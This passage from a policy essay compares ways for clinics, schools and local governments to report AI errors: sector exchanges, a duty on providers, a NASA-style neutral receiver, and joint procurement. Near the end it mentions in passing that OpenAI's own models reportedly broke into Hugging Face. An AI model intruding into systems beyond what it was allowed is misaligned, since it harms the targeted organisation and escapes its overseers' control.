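errors follow the warning. The table assumes 20 errors a week. For the lower figure for reach it uses 37%, the share of local election officials who had heard of the EI-ISAC in 2023.

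| Share of noticed errors that clinics report | Share of clinics the warning reaches | Weeks to a fix | Errors before the warning | Errors after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 6 | 120 | 76 | 196 |
| 50% | 37% | 6 | 12 | 76 | 88 |
| 50% | 90% | 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 50% | 37% | 1 | 12 | 13 | 25 |

Better reporting cuts the total number of errors by more than half. Most of the remaining errors happen because clinics never hear the warning or because the fix is slow. Reaching 90% of the clinics helps about as much as getting the fix in one week instead of six.

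### Existing exchanges or a new one

Researchers and industry groups disagree about where reports should go. When the Trump administration proposed an exchange for AI security in July 2025, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's exchange, argued against it in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It pointed out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody had set up a separate exchange for phishing. It also argued that the existing exchanges already discuss AI threats, know what their members need, and have trusted ways to receive sensitive information from the government, so the government could already send them what it knows.

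IT-ISAC is right that members are hard to replace, though it has an obvious interest in the answer. An exchange that people already know starts with a much higher value of w. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reach a similar view in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a study of public reporting systems. They would send failures of AI in medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration and failures in aviation to the aviation reporting system, with a way to flag cases that concern another agency.

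However, the IT-ISAC's argument is about attackers, and no attacker is involved when a chatbot invents a polling date. Separate exchanges also split the evidence. Suppose health, schools and local government each have an exchange, the three don't share reports, and each report of a particular fault is equally likely to go to any of them. If each exchange still needs three matching reports, it takes about five reports on average, instead of three, before one of them has enough. The 12 errors in the example would then become 20, and the 120 would become about 200.

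A new exchange would put all the reports in one place but begin with no members. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to set up a voluntary national hub for AI failures and harms. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposed a centre where the government and the leading AI developers would share information about dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Her centre would do little for a clinic, and much of its material would be highly classified. Election officials often got little from classified briefings. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because it judged that they cost more than their successes justified, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

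One compromise is a single place to call. Wei and Heim describe one that the US Coast Guard runs, the National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the agency responsible. An AI version could send a school's report to the school sector's exchange and to the provider, and keep a copy to compare with reports from clinics. The school would not have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a safety problem, a security problem or a breach of somebody's rights.

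### A federal system that lost its users

The government has already built an exchange that few organisations use. CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 under the 2015 Sharing Act. Participants connect their computers to it and exchange indicators in real time, free of charge. In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and that shared indicators had fallen by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

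The second figure is mostly due to the loss of one contributor, a federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators before it stopped in 2022. But FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the inspector general also blamed CISA for not recruiting participants.

The follow-up, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found a weaker recovery than the number of indicators suggests. Indicators rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but a single private company supplied 89% of those in the collection open to all participants. The number of participants fell to 88 in 2023 and recovered only to 105. The inspector general's staff asked 135 participants for their opinion, and ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those the staff interviewed found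 the system useful.

The system costs about $1 million a month, so CISA was spending more on 105 participants than the roughly $10 million a year it had spent on the EI-ISAC and the MS-ISAC, which served thousands of offices. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the 105 are exchanges that can pass indicators on to their members.

The 2015 Sharing Act protected companies from lawsuits throughout this period, and sharing was free and automatic, but participants still left. An AI exchange with the same advantages could easily lose its participants too. It would probably also depend on a few very large providers, and if one of them left, the number of reports would collapse, as the number of indicators did in 2022.

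### A duty on providers to pass reports on

If deployers mostly complain to their supplier anyway, the simplest design is to require the supplier to pass those complaints on. The supplier knows the product and version, so it can match reports easily. It has a list of its customers, so it can reach nearly all of them, and only it can fix the fault. The EI-ISAC had none of these advantages with voting equipment.

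Gailmard and colleagues recommend that the law require the main AI developers to report incidents and let everyone else report voluntarily, because voluntary systems tend to miss many cases. They argue that the requirement should at first cover only severe events, since a broad one could swamp the system with poor reports. Medical device reporting already works roughly this way. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who have to report, send 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main database.

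There is also some evidence that a duty to report reduces harm. In another study Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% in states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, probably because companies took more care.

The weakness is that a provider decides what counts as a fault in its own product. When American rules on defects were unclear, car manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers, or said that a problem had nothing to do with safety. One of them later recalled cars for the same problem that officials had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. An AI provider could just as easily blame a wrong dose on a doctor's unclear speech.

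A numerical trigger would leave less room for this. For instance, a rule could require a provider to tell all its customers within a week of the third report of similar errors from different customers, even if it did not accept that the tool was at fault. The provider could still argue that the errors were not similar, so someone else needs to see the reports too.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

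American aviation has used a neutral receiver for safety reports for half a century. After TWA Flight 514 crashed in 1974, the investigation found that airlines, pilots and regulators had no good way to share information about dangers, according to Flying's *ASRS* and AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, but decided that people would be franker with another organisation. In August, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, began receiving the reports through what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

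FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how it treats a report:

1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant, air traffic controller or anyone else fills in a form. One strip of the form carries the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA's staff read the report and can use the strip to contact the person with questions. They send reports of crimes and accidents, with the names, to the authorities.
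3. They stamp the date on the strip and return it to the person. NASA keeps no copy.
4. They delete anything else that could identify the people involved, then alert the FAA and others to anything urgent.
5. NASA publishes what it learns in regular reports for the whole industry.

After the third step, only the person who filed the report has proof of who wrote it. NASA no longer has the name, so a dishonest official could not look it up later. The FAA promises never to ask for identities and says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

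The strip can also help the pilot avoid a penalty. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, as evidence for a penalty, except in the case of a crime or accident. But it can still learn of the same mistake from another source, such as an air traffic controller. If it then finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will waive the fine or licence suspension on four conditions: the mistake was unintentional; it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified; the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and the pilot sent the report within ten days, which the stamped strip proves.

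The immunity is limited, since the violation can still go on the pilot's record. But it is enough to change behaviour, and AOPA says pilots often file a report to get it. When a system relies only on public spirit, each person waits for others to report. The ASRS instead rewards reporting with immunity, which the regulator can easily grant. By 2023 it had received more than two million reports.

The Federal Railroad Administration made the best-known attempt to copy it, also with NASA. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the AI industry would do better, because its companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, it has few unions to help run a scheme, and AI causes harm in many more fields.

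These are strong reasons to doubt that AI developers would report on themselves, but weaker reasons to doubt that nurses and clerks would report on a tool they use. Airlines compete too, but the ASRS takes reports from individuals, whether or not their employer approves. The railway scheme, by contrast, seems to have depended on companies signing up. A receiver for AI incidents should probably accept reports from anyone who uses the tool.

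A reporting program could offer small deployers less protection than the FAA offers pilots, though. The FAA can waive its own penalties for pilots who report, but no agency licenses people to use chatbots, and a clinic worries more about a patient's lawsuit than a regulator's fine. Protection would have to come from a law that kept reports out of court. This may hardly matter for near misses. A nurse who catches a tenfold dosing error in an AI-drafted note has little to hide, much like an election office that reports a bomb threat, but a doctor who signed the note without reading it would need the protection.

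A law can require people to report incidents and still protect those who do. European aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes names from the reports, and does not punish honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests the same approach for the reports the EU's AI Act will require. However, Wei and Heim found that it is rare for one system to be designed both to learn from mistakes and to hold people responsible for them, and they think two separate systems may work better.

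In American health care, a neutral receiver already accepts AI reports. Since 1972, ECRI has run a free, confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology, which now explicitly covers errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they find a danger, they warn manufacturers, health care providers and regulators. The clinic with the tenfold dose could use it today. Schools and counties have nothing comparable. Public databases of AI incidents cannot fill the gap because, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, they cover many industries without the specialist investigators that aviation has.

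### What each design is good at

| Design | Getting reports | Matching them | Reaching deployers and fixing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sector exchanges | Members know whom to call | Poor if one fault crosses several fields | Reach their members, can't fix anything |
| New AI exchange | Has to recruit everyone | Good, if enough reports arrive | Reaches few at first, can't fix anything |
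| Duty on providers | Deployers call the supplier anyway | Easy, but the provider may deny the match | Can reach every customer and fix the fault |
| Neutral receiver | Best protection for the person reporting | Good, with expert staff | Needs the provider's help for both |

The last two designs complement each other, so a clinic could send the same short report to the supplier and to a neutral receiver. If the supplier told ten clinics that each had a one-off problem, the receiver would have all ten reports. It could then ask the provider to warn its customers and, if the provider refused, publish the pattern without naming any clinic. This arrangement would cost money every year, as Illinois's navigators did, because someone qualified has to read the reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends an investigative board to find the causes of the most significant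 incidents.

### Local governments that buy together

Small deployers could write part of the duty on providers into their contracts, without a new law. A single county has little power to demand this from a large provider, but a group of counties has more.

The City of San José in California found that AI suppliers were hesitant to answer questions about privacy and how their products use data, and other governments had the same trouble. San José called a first meeting in November 2023, which about 50 agencies attended, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition*. The group became the GovAI Coalition, which had more than 150 local, county and state agencies when it launched publicly in March 2024, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). It now has more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies in several countries, the news site ArcaMax reports.

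Its first products were documents that any agency could copy. Suppliers fill in an "AI FactSheet" with technical details of their system before a government buys it, and standard clauses cover the contract. The City of San José also lists a template plan for responding to AI incidents, guides to uses that other agencies are testing, and a register of suppliers' systems.

This approach keeps learning decentralised but gains some of the benefits of central direction. Nobody has to use the clauses, but a supplier that sees the same ones in many contracts has a reason to accept them for all its customers. The approach also resembles the 2018 election security handbook's advice on supplier contracts.

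A contract clause about incidents could require the provider to tell every customer about a fault that several have reported, announce updates in advance, and keep logs for a year. It could also state that the customer may report faults to others, in case a confidentiality clause suggests otherwise. When one agency finds a fault, the register of suppliers could show which others to call, as the Illinois programme's survey of equipment did for election offices.

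The coalition has so far mostly produced templates, which are useful only to agencies that read them before signing a contract. San José has staff who work on AI and privacy, but a township that gets a chatbot as part of its website package may not know that it has bought any AI. Terms negotiated by large agencies would still help such a township if the provider gave them to all its customers.

### The pilot with OpenAI

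The Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs the MS-ISAC, announced a pilot with OpenAI on 3 September 2026. State and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, of different sizes and skill levels, will use OpenAI's technology to find security weaknesses, check whether they are real, decide which to fix first, and help fix them. The Center will then publish guidance and lessons for others.

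The pilot concerns cybersecurity rather than AI incidents, but it addresses the same weakness: small offices notice too little. If AI can read logs that nobody at an office reads, it raises d where d was close to zero. The pilot could also show small offices what they can do with AI while attackers are getting better tools. Sasha Baker of OpenAI called this a "defender's window".

The pilot's drawback is that participants depend on one provider. It began six weeks after OpenAI, which is helping local governments find intruders, announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. If something similar happened to a county in the pilot, the county might be relying on OpenAI both to detect the break-in and to admit responsibility. The Center might also one day have to warn its members about a fault in OpenAI's product. In its announcement, the Center promises lessons learned but does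 not explain how participants should report the tool's errors, or who outside the two organisations would see those reports.

Offices that depend on the same tool are also more likely to miss the same attacks. Suppose ten offices face the same attack and each has an even chance of noticing it. If they notice independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. If all ten rely on the same tool, and it has an even chance of recognising the attack, the chance that all ten miss it is one in two. An exchange works because its members notice different things, and the pilot could reduce that variety even while it makes each office better at noticing attacks.

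The Center can limit the problem with little work. Its own analysts could check a random sample of the records in which the tool found nothing, and the Center could tell all its members, including those outside the pilot, how often the tool was wrong.
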